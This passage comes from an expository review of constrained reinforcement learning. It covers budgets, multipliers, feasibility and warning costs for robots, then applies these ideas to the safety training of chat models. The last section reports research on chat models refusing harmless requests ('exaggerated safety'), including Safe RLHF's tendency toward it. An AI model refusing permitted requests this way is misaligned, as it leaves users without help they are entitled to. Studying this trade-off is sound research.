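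CCPO collects data with policies trained at a few budgets. Its critics predict future reward and cost as a product of two parts, one that depends on the state and action and one that depends only on the budget. For any new budget, CCPO solves a small convex problem to find a multiplier, which it uses to shift the current policy's action probabilities towards high reward and low cost. It then trains the policy to imitate the shifted probabilities. The multiplier is computed from the critics' estimates at each update rather than from a running sum of past violations.

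Yao and colleagues trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. Ten of the 13 test budgets were new, and four of those were outside the training range. At the new budgets, the average excess over the budget was between 0.3 and 1.5 on four tasks and 3.3 on the fifth, where a four-legged ant robot runs between two boundaries. A simpler method, a multiplier version of Soft Actor-Critic with the budget as an extra input, had excesses between 6 and 15.

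Another comparison method blended the actions of two policies trained at the nearest budgets. On the ant task, a blend of TRPO-Lagrangian policies barely exceeded its budget and earned about 8% less reward than CCPO. On a task where a drone runs between boundaries, the same kind of blend exceeded its budget by 60 on average. CCPO was therefore the most consistent method but not the safest on every task. The averages don't show whether the excess came mainly from budgets outside the training range.

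The guarantee bounds the excess for budgets within a chosen interval, provided that the training budgets divide it evenly and that the budget's part of the critic is close to a polynomial. Extending this to zero would be risky. In the speed problem, the best reward is √d, and no polynomial can match its infinite slope at zero. CCPO also finds its target policy by multiplying the current action probabilities by positive numbers, so every action that was possible stays possible. If any of those actions leads to a violation, no finite multiplier can bring the cost to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues did not test budgets below 10.

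Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train agents that adapt to a new task without changing their weights. At each step, a Transformer chooses the next action based on the history of its attempts and the budget left in the current episode. It learns by imitating a scripted teacher that explores more when more budget remains.

Kwon and colleagues compared teachers that always started with the largest budget against teachers whose starting budget varied. With a constant starting budget, the Transformer sees a small remaining budget only after the teacher has incurred cost, so it never learns to begin an episode cautiously. In a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, varied budgets raised the final return, lowered the average cost, and cut the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. On two navigation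 tasks, they nearly doubled the return, but cost rose on both. Varied budgets therefore helped the agent earn more return but did not reliably keep it within budget.

The test budgets came from the same range as the training budgets, so these results are little evidence of how the method handles budgets outside it. Even within that range, the basic method exceeded its budget in 12% to 36% of episodes on four of the five environments. To correct this, Kwon and colleagues added a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted immediate cost less likely. It starts at zero and changes after each test episode according to how far the cost was over or under the budget. On an ant robot with a hidden speed limit, this version exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes instead of 36%, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess over all episodes was the same. They state that the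 method does not guarantee staying within the budget.

With a starting budget of zero, this multiplier could rise but never fall, just like one used in training. The effect would last only for the 10 to 50 episodes the agent spends on one task, because the multiplier restarts at zero for the next task.

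## Replacing the average budget with limits at each state

A single budget limits only the average cost over all starting states, no matter how training adjusts it. Another family of methods first identifies the states from which the agent can still avoid a violation, then limits the cost at each of those states separately. In the remaining states, most of these methods only minimize harm.

### States from which a violation can still be avoided

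Suppose a car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it starts 12 metres from a wall, a good policy can avoid a crash, but if it starts 8 metres away, no policy can.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use a braking task like this one to introduce the feasible set. A policy that starts in state s has expected discounted cost v_C(s). The feasible set at a limit d contains every state where some policy has v_C(s) at or below d, and all other states are infeasible. When d is 0, the feasible states are those from which some policy never violates the constraint. The feasible set depends on the environment and the limit, so a badly trained car may crash from 12 metres even though that state is feasible.

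An average budget counts avoidable and unavoidable cost together. If 2% of starts are too close to a wall to avoid a crash, as in the earlier example, a budget of 0.05 permits avoidable crashes in 3% of episodes. On a track where 4% of starts are that close, the same budget permits them in only 1%. Under a budget of zero, the unavoidable crashes raise the multiplier at every update, and the larger multiplier penalises risk just as heavily when the car has 30 metres to spare.

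Ma, Guan and colleagues trained a braking policy with one average constraint, using only starts from which the car could stop. They then tested it from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The starts from which it avoided a collision matched the true feasible set poorly.

### One multiplier for each state

Their method, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), requires v_C(s) ≤ d at every feasible starting state. Each state needs its own multiplier λ(s), so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier. With v_R(s) for the expected discounted reward from s, the policy maximises the average over states of

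v_R(s) − λ(s) (v_C(s) − d)

The network's output rises at states where a critic estimates a cost above d and falls where the estimate is below d. If training worked perfectly, the multiplier would show what kind of state the agent is in:

- It is zero inside the feasible set, where the best policy has a cost under the limit.
- It is positive and finite on the edge, where the limit holds back reward.
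- It grows without bound at infeasible states, because their cost stays above the limit under every policy.

A growing multiplier therefore points to a problem in particular states instead of adding a penalty in all of them. The multiplier can't reach infinity during training, so Ma, Guan and colleagues set a threshold based on the ratio of the average sizes of the reward and cost gradients, which came to 2 on their navigation tasks. In one test episode, the multiplier rose above 2 when a moving block came close, and the robot turned and waited. Once the block had passed, the multiplier dropped and the robot drove on.

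The table shows their results on two Safety Gym tasks, with a limit equivalent to unsafe behaviour on 10% of steps. An unsafe episode is one that exceeds this rate.

| Algorithm | PointButton return | Unsafe episodes | CarGoal return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 3 of 100 | 7.5 | 8 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 66 of 100 | 11.0 | 47 of 100 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 52 of 100 | 12.5 | 69 of 100 |
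| CPO | 25.7 | 73 of 100 | 18.6 | 77 of 100 |

FAC kept far more episodes within the limit, but with somewhat lower return. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 9.8% unsafe steps on CarGoal, so it met the average constraint even though nearly half its episodes broke the limit. But the limit was loose, allowing 100 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, four times the customary budget of 25. FAC also builds on Soft Actor-Critic, while its competitors build on PPO and TRPO, so the multiplier network may not explain the whole difference.

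On three tasks with a speed limit, FAC earned the highest return of the four algorithms. Ma, Guan and colleagues also prove, under convexity assumptions, that limits at every state allow at least as much reward as an average limit. When every start is feasible, the two must allow the same maximum reward, because any policy that meets the limit from every start also meets it on average. FAC's higher returns must therefore come from better training.

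At a zero budget, the three-way diagnosis no longer works. No state can have a cost under the limit, so every feasible state is on the edge, and the update lowers λ(s) only through errors in the critic. The only sign that a state is feasible is that its multiplier should eventually stop rising. Ganai and colleagues ran FAC with a limit of zero and found that it generally reduced violations but earned less reward.

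### Weighting each state by its chance of violation

Ganai and colleagues' own method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), estimates feasibility directly. It learns p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will reach a violation from s. The policy then maximises, averaged over states,

(1 − p(s)) (v_R(s) − λ v_C(s)) − p(s) v_C(s)

Where p is 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian with a zero budget. Where p is 1, the reward term disappears and the agent only tries to reduce cost. The car 8 metres from the wall therefore brakes as hard as it can, while the car with 30 metres to spare still tries to earn reward.

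The update for λ is also multiplied by 1 − p(s). Starts where a violation is unavoidable have p = 1 and add nothing to λ, which removes one cause of its endless growth. The factor helps much less when every state carries a small risk. In the example where falling boxes hit one robot in ten on the detour, p and the expected cost are both 0.1 at the start. Each update there adds 0.09 times the step size instead of 0.1 times, so λ keeps climbing until it reaches RESPO's maximum.

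Ganai and colleagues compare their method, RESPO, with an earlier reachability method that limits the worst single future violation. Under that limit, a policy can reduce every smaller violation without improving its score, and may keep violating the constraint indefinitely. RESPO sums the cost instead. For deterministic environments, Ganai and colleagues prove that if the agent can get back into the feasible set, the best policy for RESPO's objective does so at the lowest total discounted cost, provided γ is close enough to 1.

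RESPO's convergence proof covers finite problems and reaches a locally optimal policy. It assumes that some policy has zero cost from every feasible start, and does not need the slack that Slater's condition requires. RESPO had no violations on a running task with a speed limit. On PointButton, the earlier reachability method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget had few violations and a reward close to zero.

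RESPO depends on an accurate estimate of p. If p is too high at a safe state, the reward there gets too little weight, and the agent may stay idle. If p is too low at a state where violation is unavoidable, the cost there raises λ for every state. The learning rule also discounts p, so a certain violation 100 steps ahead gives p = 0.37 when γ is 0.99.

The speed at which the estimate p is learned also matters. It should describe the safest policy, but if it is learned too quickly, it describes the current policy, which may be much less safe. If it is learned too slowly, λ can become very large before p is accurate. Ganai and colleagues tested both cases, and each produced a conservative policy with poor reward.

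### Steadying a network of multipliers

A network that outputs a multiplier for each state is harder to train than a single multiplier because changing its output at one state also changes it at similar states. If the multiplier overshoots beside an obstacle, the agent may start avoiding safe ground nearby. When the agent stops visiting a dangerous area, later updates can also erase the penalty there. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives these reasons for the oscillation that Ma, Guan and colleagues list as an unsolved problem with FAC.

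The 2026 method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a squared penalty to the objective, as Dai and colleagues' method does for a single multiplier. Let F(s) be the excess cost at a state and ρ the weight of the squared penalty. At states over the limit, the policy minimises

λ(s) F(s) + (ρ/2) F(s)²

in addition to maximising reward. The pressure to reduce cost is then λ(s) + ρF(s), which responds at once to a new violation. With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and F = 0.3, it is 3.5, while an ordinary Lagrangian would still apply 2.

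ALaM also replaces the gradient step on the multiplier network. It computes a target for each sampled state,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and fits the network to these targets by regression, in five small steps after every 200 policy updates. The weight ρ grows by 1% whenever the typical violation is above 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. FAC and the other multiplier methods ran on the same Soft Actor-Critic base, so this comparison isolates the treatment of constraints better than the one in the FAC paper. FAC and a single-multiplier version both oscillated strongly. A PID controller reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. Replacing the regression with gradient steps on the network, while keeping the squared penalty, increased oscillation, which suggests that the regression helps.

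Maps of the learned multipliers also look physically sensible. Around an obstacle, ALaM's multipliers increased with the robot's speed, as its braking distance grew. Inside the obstacle, they decreased with speed, because a faster robot leaves sooner. At high speed, FAC's network marked almost everything as dangerous.

The proof that ALaM converges assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, that each policy update finds the exact optimum, and that the network fits its targets perfectly. Reward is not concave in general, so the proof does not cover the algorithm the researchers ran.

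ALaM does not remove the problem with a zero limit either. When the limit is zero, F is never negative, so the target is never below the current multiplier. With the default tolerance of 0.1 at each state, F can be as low as −0.1, and a multiplier can fall by up to 0.5 per update when ρ is 5. But this tolerance also allows states where the next step has a one-in-ten chance of being a violation.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

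A limit can also apply to the total cost of each episode, which is what the battery-powered robot needed. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent budget to what the agent observes. Without discounting, the budget starts at z₀ = d and shrinks with each cost:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

While z is at least 0, the agent earns the ordinary reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large fixed penalty n at each remaining step instead. With a budget of 25, the scattered and lingering policies from earlier never trigger the penalty, but the rare-disaster policy triggers it in one episode out of 40.

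The method has no multiplier. It changes the environment instead of the learning algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could apply it to PPO, TRPO, Soft Actor-Critic and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment. They prove that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite total penalty stays within the budget with probability 1. A finite penalty n only approximates this.

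On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, all their versions of the model-free algorithms stayed within the budget in every test episode, while CPO and the multiplier methods exceeded it in some. Each test used 100 episodes, so at 95% confidence the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. On a Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, a few episodes exceeded the budget, and the average reward was lower than for TRPO-Lagrangian.

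The agent needs to see the remaining budget, z. In a double-pendulum task with varied starting positions, removing z from the observations made the policy much too cautious and left part of the budget unused. Including z also lets one policy handle several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few outliers. Training with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 made the outliers much less of a problem.

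A starting budget of zero takes away most of what z offers. It stays at 0 until the first violation and is negative from then on, so it never warns the agent that the budget is running low. The software also divides each cost by d, which is undefined at zero. Sootla and colleagues' formulas still work without that step, but they amount to a fixed penalty for the first violation:

- The size of the penalty depends on when the violation happens. With n = 200, a violation with 100 steps left costs about 20,000, and one with 10 steps left costs about 2,000. A violation on the last step costs nothing, because the penalty starts on the following step.
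- After the first violation, every action has the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid a second one. RESPO, by contrast, keeps trying to reduce cost.

The designer also has to guess n, much as they would have to guess the fixed penalty rate that a budget was meant to replace. In the double-pendulum experiments, with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

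### Costs that warn before a violation

All these methods can still fail if the cost is 0 until harm occurs. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent trained on such a cost cannot settle on a policy with no violations, because without violations it stops receiving penalties and loses its knowledge of the danger.

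They replace the cost with a safety index, a number that rises before a collision. For an obstacle at distance x, with a required minimum distance D, the index is

φ = σ + Dⁿ − xⁿ − k ẋ

Here ẋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the agent approaches. The designer chooses the positive numbers σ, n and k. At every step, the agent must satisfy

φ(next state) ≤ max(φ(state) − η, 0)

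While φ is well below zero, it may rise as far as zero. If it is positive, it must fall by at least η > 0 per step until it reaches zero.

Suppose σ = 0.1, D = 1 metre, n = 1 and k = 0.5, and the car can brake at 5 m/s² as before. At 3 metres from the wall, φ is −0.9 if the car is moving at 2 m/s and 0.6 if it is moving at 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, the car would need 2.5 metres to stop. The index is therefore positive, indicating danger, while the car is still two metres from breaking the minimum distance.

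Ma, Liu and colleagues train a critic to predict how far above or below the allowed index the next step will be. The critic predicts only one step ahead, so it doesn't have to learn from rare collisions far in the future. A multiplier network enforces the constraint, as in FAC.

This index fixes the problem of a multiplier that can never fall. When a car's index stays at −0.9, it is 0.9 below the limit of 0, so the multiplier decreases. Negative values don't undermine the safety requirement as negative costs would in an average budget, because the limit applies at each step and a safe step cannot offset a dangerous one.

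If the environment is deterministic and some action always satisfies the constraint, a policy that starts in a safe state and always obeys the constraint stays safe. Ma, Liu and colleagues report no violations after convergence on any of their tasks, which included autonomous driving with a real vehicle controller in the loop. Their method needs the distance and its rate of change, so it does not suit an agent whose sensors can't measure them.

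A badly chosen index can forbid safe behaviour and permit dangerous behaviour. With the same numbers, a car 1.9 metres from the wall at 2 m/s has an index of 0.2 and must change course or slow down, although it could stop with 1.5 metres left. At 6.5 metres and 10 m/s, the index is −0.4, which is allowed, but the car needs 10 metres to stop and will crash. Both errors occur because the index grows linearly with speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed.

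AutoCost, by He and colleagues, uses evolution to search for a warning cost that is added to the environment's own cost. The warning cost is a function with 41 adjustable parameters. The search trains agents with each candidate function, keeps the candidates that do best, and varies them to produce the next generation. With 50 candidates per generation and one training run each, five generations take 250 runs, as many as Spoor and colleagues' sweep for one task. Like that sweep, the search needs a simulator.

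He and colleagues report that agents trained with the evolved cost reached zero violations after convergence. A graded cost gives the critic information from ordinary steps near an obstacle, so the multiplier has a cost signal to scale before a collision.

However, a zero budget now forbids everything the new cost penalises. For example, the simpler hand-written cost from He and colleagues penalised the robot for each step towards the nearest obstacle. Under a strict zero budget, a robot could not approach a wide gap between two hazards, because it would have to move closer to one of them first. It could not drive towards a goal beside a hazard either, even from across the arena. An evolved function may have similar effects that are harder to spot, since its 41 parameters have no obvious physical meaning.

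## Average budgets in the safety training of language models

Training a language model involves the same choice between one average budget and many separate limits, with prompts in place of starting states. A chat model is a policy that takes a prompt and produces a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns from their choices to score responses, and the chat model learns to produce responses that score higher. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime.

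### Helpfulness as reward, harm as cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From these judgements, a reward model learned a helpfulness score R and a cost model learned a harm score C. The ideal constraint was C ≤ 0 for every response y to every prompt x. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

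maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes the budget as a setting for controlling the probability of harmful responses. The budget was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. It appears in a table of training settings alongside the learning rates, much as the budget of 25 does in Safety Gym.

A budget can be negative because the cost model uses the safety labels to place its zero. It learns to predict the probability that a crowdworker would mark a response as harmful:

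P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 therefore means even odds that an answer is harmful, a cost of 3 means about a 95% chance, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. These figures are approximate because the rankings also affect the scores. Zero marks the line between harmless and harmful, and costs can fall below it, so a budget of 0 here differs from the zero budgets discussed earlier. There is usually strict slack, because a model that mostly gives harmless answers has an average cost below zero.

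This lets the multiplier fall as well as rise. Dai and colleagues update it with

λ ← λ × exp(α λ (J_C − d))

where J_C is a moving average of the cost and α is a step size. At their later α of 0.04, a cost 5 over budget raises λ from 4 to 8.9 in one update, and a cost 5 under budget lowers it from 4 to 1.8. In training, λ became smaller once the model met the constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that take images as well as text.

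Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty rates between 0.01 and 100. Rates of 0.5 or less and rates of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Rates of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the results of the adjustable multiplier higher.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers and new human judgements, so the result doesn't show how much the stricter budget of −3 contributed.

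### How safe answers pay for harmful ones

If a model's responses have a cost of −3 on nine prompts and +20 on the tenth, the average is −0.7, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though one answer is very harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

Markov's inequality, which limited how many robot episodes could contain a violation, works with signed costs only after shifting the scores. If no response can score below −L, then C + L is never negative, and

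P(C ≥ 0) ≤ (d + L) / L

If L = 15, a budget of 0 gives no protection, since the bound is 100%, and a budget of −3 still allows up to 80% of responses to be harmful. To guarantee at most 1%, the budget has to be −14.85, which is only 0.15 above the lowest possible cost. A budget is hard to meet when it is near the lowest average cost the model can reach, so a signed score moves the difficulty from zero to a negative budget.

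Compensation also affects what the model learns. With a multiplier of λ, lowering the cost of a response by 10 adds 10λ to the training objective, whether the cost goes from +10 to 0 or from −3 to −13. If making harmless answers more cautious is easier than fixing harmful ones, training can do that instead. Peng and colleagues describe an outcome in which some responses are overly restrictive while others remain unsafe.

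### A constraint on every prompt

RePO, the method of Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer cannot offset a harmful one. The constraint is that the average of these rectified costs equals zero. Because this is a true zero budget, Slater's condition probably fails, as Peng and colleagues note, and the penalty weight λ can never decrease. They cap λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for another model. Alpaca-7B started with an average cost of 6.24, and its rectified average is at least as high. With their step size of 0.1, λ would rise from 1 to its cap of 15 in at most 23 updates if costs stayed at that level.

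RePO splits each batch to limit how much a large λ weakens the reward signal. Safe responses train on reward alone, and unsafe responses train on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). At λ = 15, reward keeps only a sixteenth of its weight on unsafe responses. PPO-Lagrangian on a robot reduces the weight of reward on all data, safe or unsafe.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, which trains for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Reward changes are relative to the starting model.

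| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Responses with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 | Reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
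| | Stepwise | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama results clearly show compensation. Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 below its budget of 0, yet 23% of its responses had a positive cost. The shares in the fourth column probably make all the methods look safer than they are, because the shares come from the cost model that Peng and colleagues used in training. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts and found many more unsafe responses.

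Peng and colleagues present the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the training setups also differed in other ways. On Llama, they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. They also kept λ at 1 or more in their Safe RLHF run, so cost had at least half the weight even when the average cost was far under budget. This may be part of why the average cost fell so far below zero and the reward dropped. The evidence that average constraints leave harmful responses in place is strong, but it is less certain how much of RePO's advantage comes from rectification.

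### A constraint with a confidence level

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average but allow for the error in estimating it. During training, the constraint is

mean(C) + K × (standard deviation of C) ≤ d

where K depends on the confidence level and the number of samples. Afterwards, a test on prompts kept out of training computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is over the budget, the procedure returns "no solution found" instead of a model. At a tolerance of 10%, the chance of returning a model whose true average is over budget should be at most 10%.

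The guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts. In the example of nine scores of −3 and one of +20, the standard deviation is about 7.3 and the 90% upper bound on the average is about 2.5, so the model fails the test. With 1,000 responses in the same proportions, the bound drops to about −0.4, and the model passes although a tenth of its answers are very harmful. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, and it applies to the cost model's scores, which may be wrong.

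Another weakness of those scores is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. A ranking depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost for a prompt would fit the rankings equally well. The rankings therefore don't place zero at the line between harmless and harmful, yet Chittepu and colleagues count every response with a cost below zero as safe when they report that 97% to 99% of responses are safe.

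In 30 trials with a small model, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. If the trials had been independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% tolerance. They were not fully independent, because Chittepu and colleagues resampled one dataset.

They also trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five budgets. Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while their method met all five. Their method used the same cost model, so the two strictest budgets were feasible, and Safe RLHF missed them because of how it trained. Their method probably met them because the extra term in its training constraint works as a safety margin, like training a robot below its stated budget. The comparison covers only whether each model met its budget, not how helpful it remained.

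### Choosing the threshold

Wachi and colleagues include a threshold in their theory but never set one in their experiments. They argue that estimates of a language model's safety are too noisy to use for updating a multiplier during training. Instead, they try a range of multipliers, or average the weights of a helpful model and a very cautious one in different proportions, and examine the resulting trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

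A sweep works better here than in the shortcut problem, where no fixed multiplier picks out the policy for a budget of 0.2. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so the best policy changes smoothly with λ. If the shortcut agent starts out choosing each route half the time and β is 0.1, the best probability of taking the shortcut is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 0.5)/0.1))

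Setting the multiplier λ to 0.64 gives p = 0.2. No finite λ gives p = 0, so a constraint on every prompt cannot be met if the starting model sometimes gives harmful answers. But the required λ grows slowly as p falls, from 0.96 at p = 0.01 to 1.42 at p = 0.0001.

Later methods mostly keep the threshold as a number for the user to supply:

- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) compares several thresholds and settles on 1.495 because it gives a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its multiplier first rises, then falls once the cost is under the threshold.
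- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier, which brings back the problem of guessing the rate.
- *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a user-specified average budget and caps the multiplier.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and trades reward against cost while the model writes its response.

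Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also take the thresholds as given but require every policy used in training to meet them. A barrier keeps the model away from the limit, so training has to start from a model whose average costs are strictly below the thresholds. They suggest that an ordinary model with no safety training could be the starting point, but that depends on the threshold. Alpaca-7B's average cost of 6.24 would rule it out at a budget of 0. In their experiments, a multiplier method came closer to the best reward but repeatedly broke the constraint during training.

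### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model can lower its cost by refusing too many requests, much as a robot can by standing still, but this makes it less helpful on harmless requests. Wachi and colleagues report that Safe RLHF often produces this "exaggerated safety" behaviour. They also found that measuring helpfulness on risky prompts can hide the problem, because GPT-4 rated some very cautious models as more helpful on those prompts than people did. They therefore tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and harmlessness on 83 risky ones.

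Evidence that a tighter budget causes more refusals is indirect. In the 2025 comparison that led to the choice of 1.495 as the threshold, lowering the threshold made responses less harmful and less helpful on average. More refusals could explain this, but so could vaguer answers. Neither this comparison nor the test of five budgets by Chittepu and colleagues included a count of refusals.

Some studies count refusals directly while using other methods to change how readily a model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthens refusal by shifting a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. As the shift gets stronger, the model refuses more harmful and harmless prompts alike, and the gap between the two refusal rates is widest at intermediate strengths, then closes. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that a model trained only on examples of refusal refuses nearly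 all harmful prompts but loses much of its ability to tell them from harmless ones.

*RISA* (2026) varies a refusal threshold when the model responds, not during training. Raising it cut refusals of harmless prompts by at most 3 percentage points and weakened protection against harmful ones. The trade-off also differed between models. Before any adjustment, Qwen2.5-3B refused 20 of 100 harmless prompts on sensitive topics and 69 of 100 harmful ones, while Qwen3-4B refused 7 and 73, so a model can refuse fewer harmless prompts without refusing fewer harmful ones.

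The robot experiments may exaggerate the danger for chat models in one respect. A robot has to learn its task while the multiplier pushes it away from hazards. A chat model can answer questions before safety training starts, and both the KL penalty and continued practice on ordinary instructions help preserve that ability. RePO's penalty could never fall, yet its reward rose slightly on both models, whereas robots under a zero budget often lost most of their reward. But RePO's rewards come from the test prompts of a safety dataset, so they are weak evidence about whether the model began refusing everyday requests.
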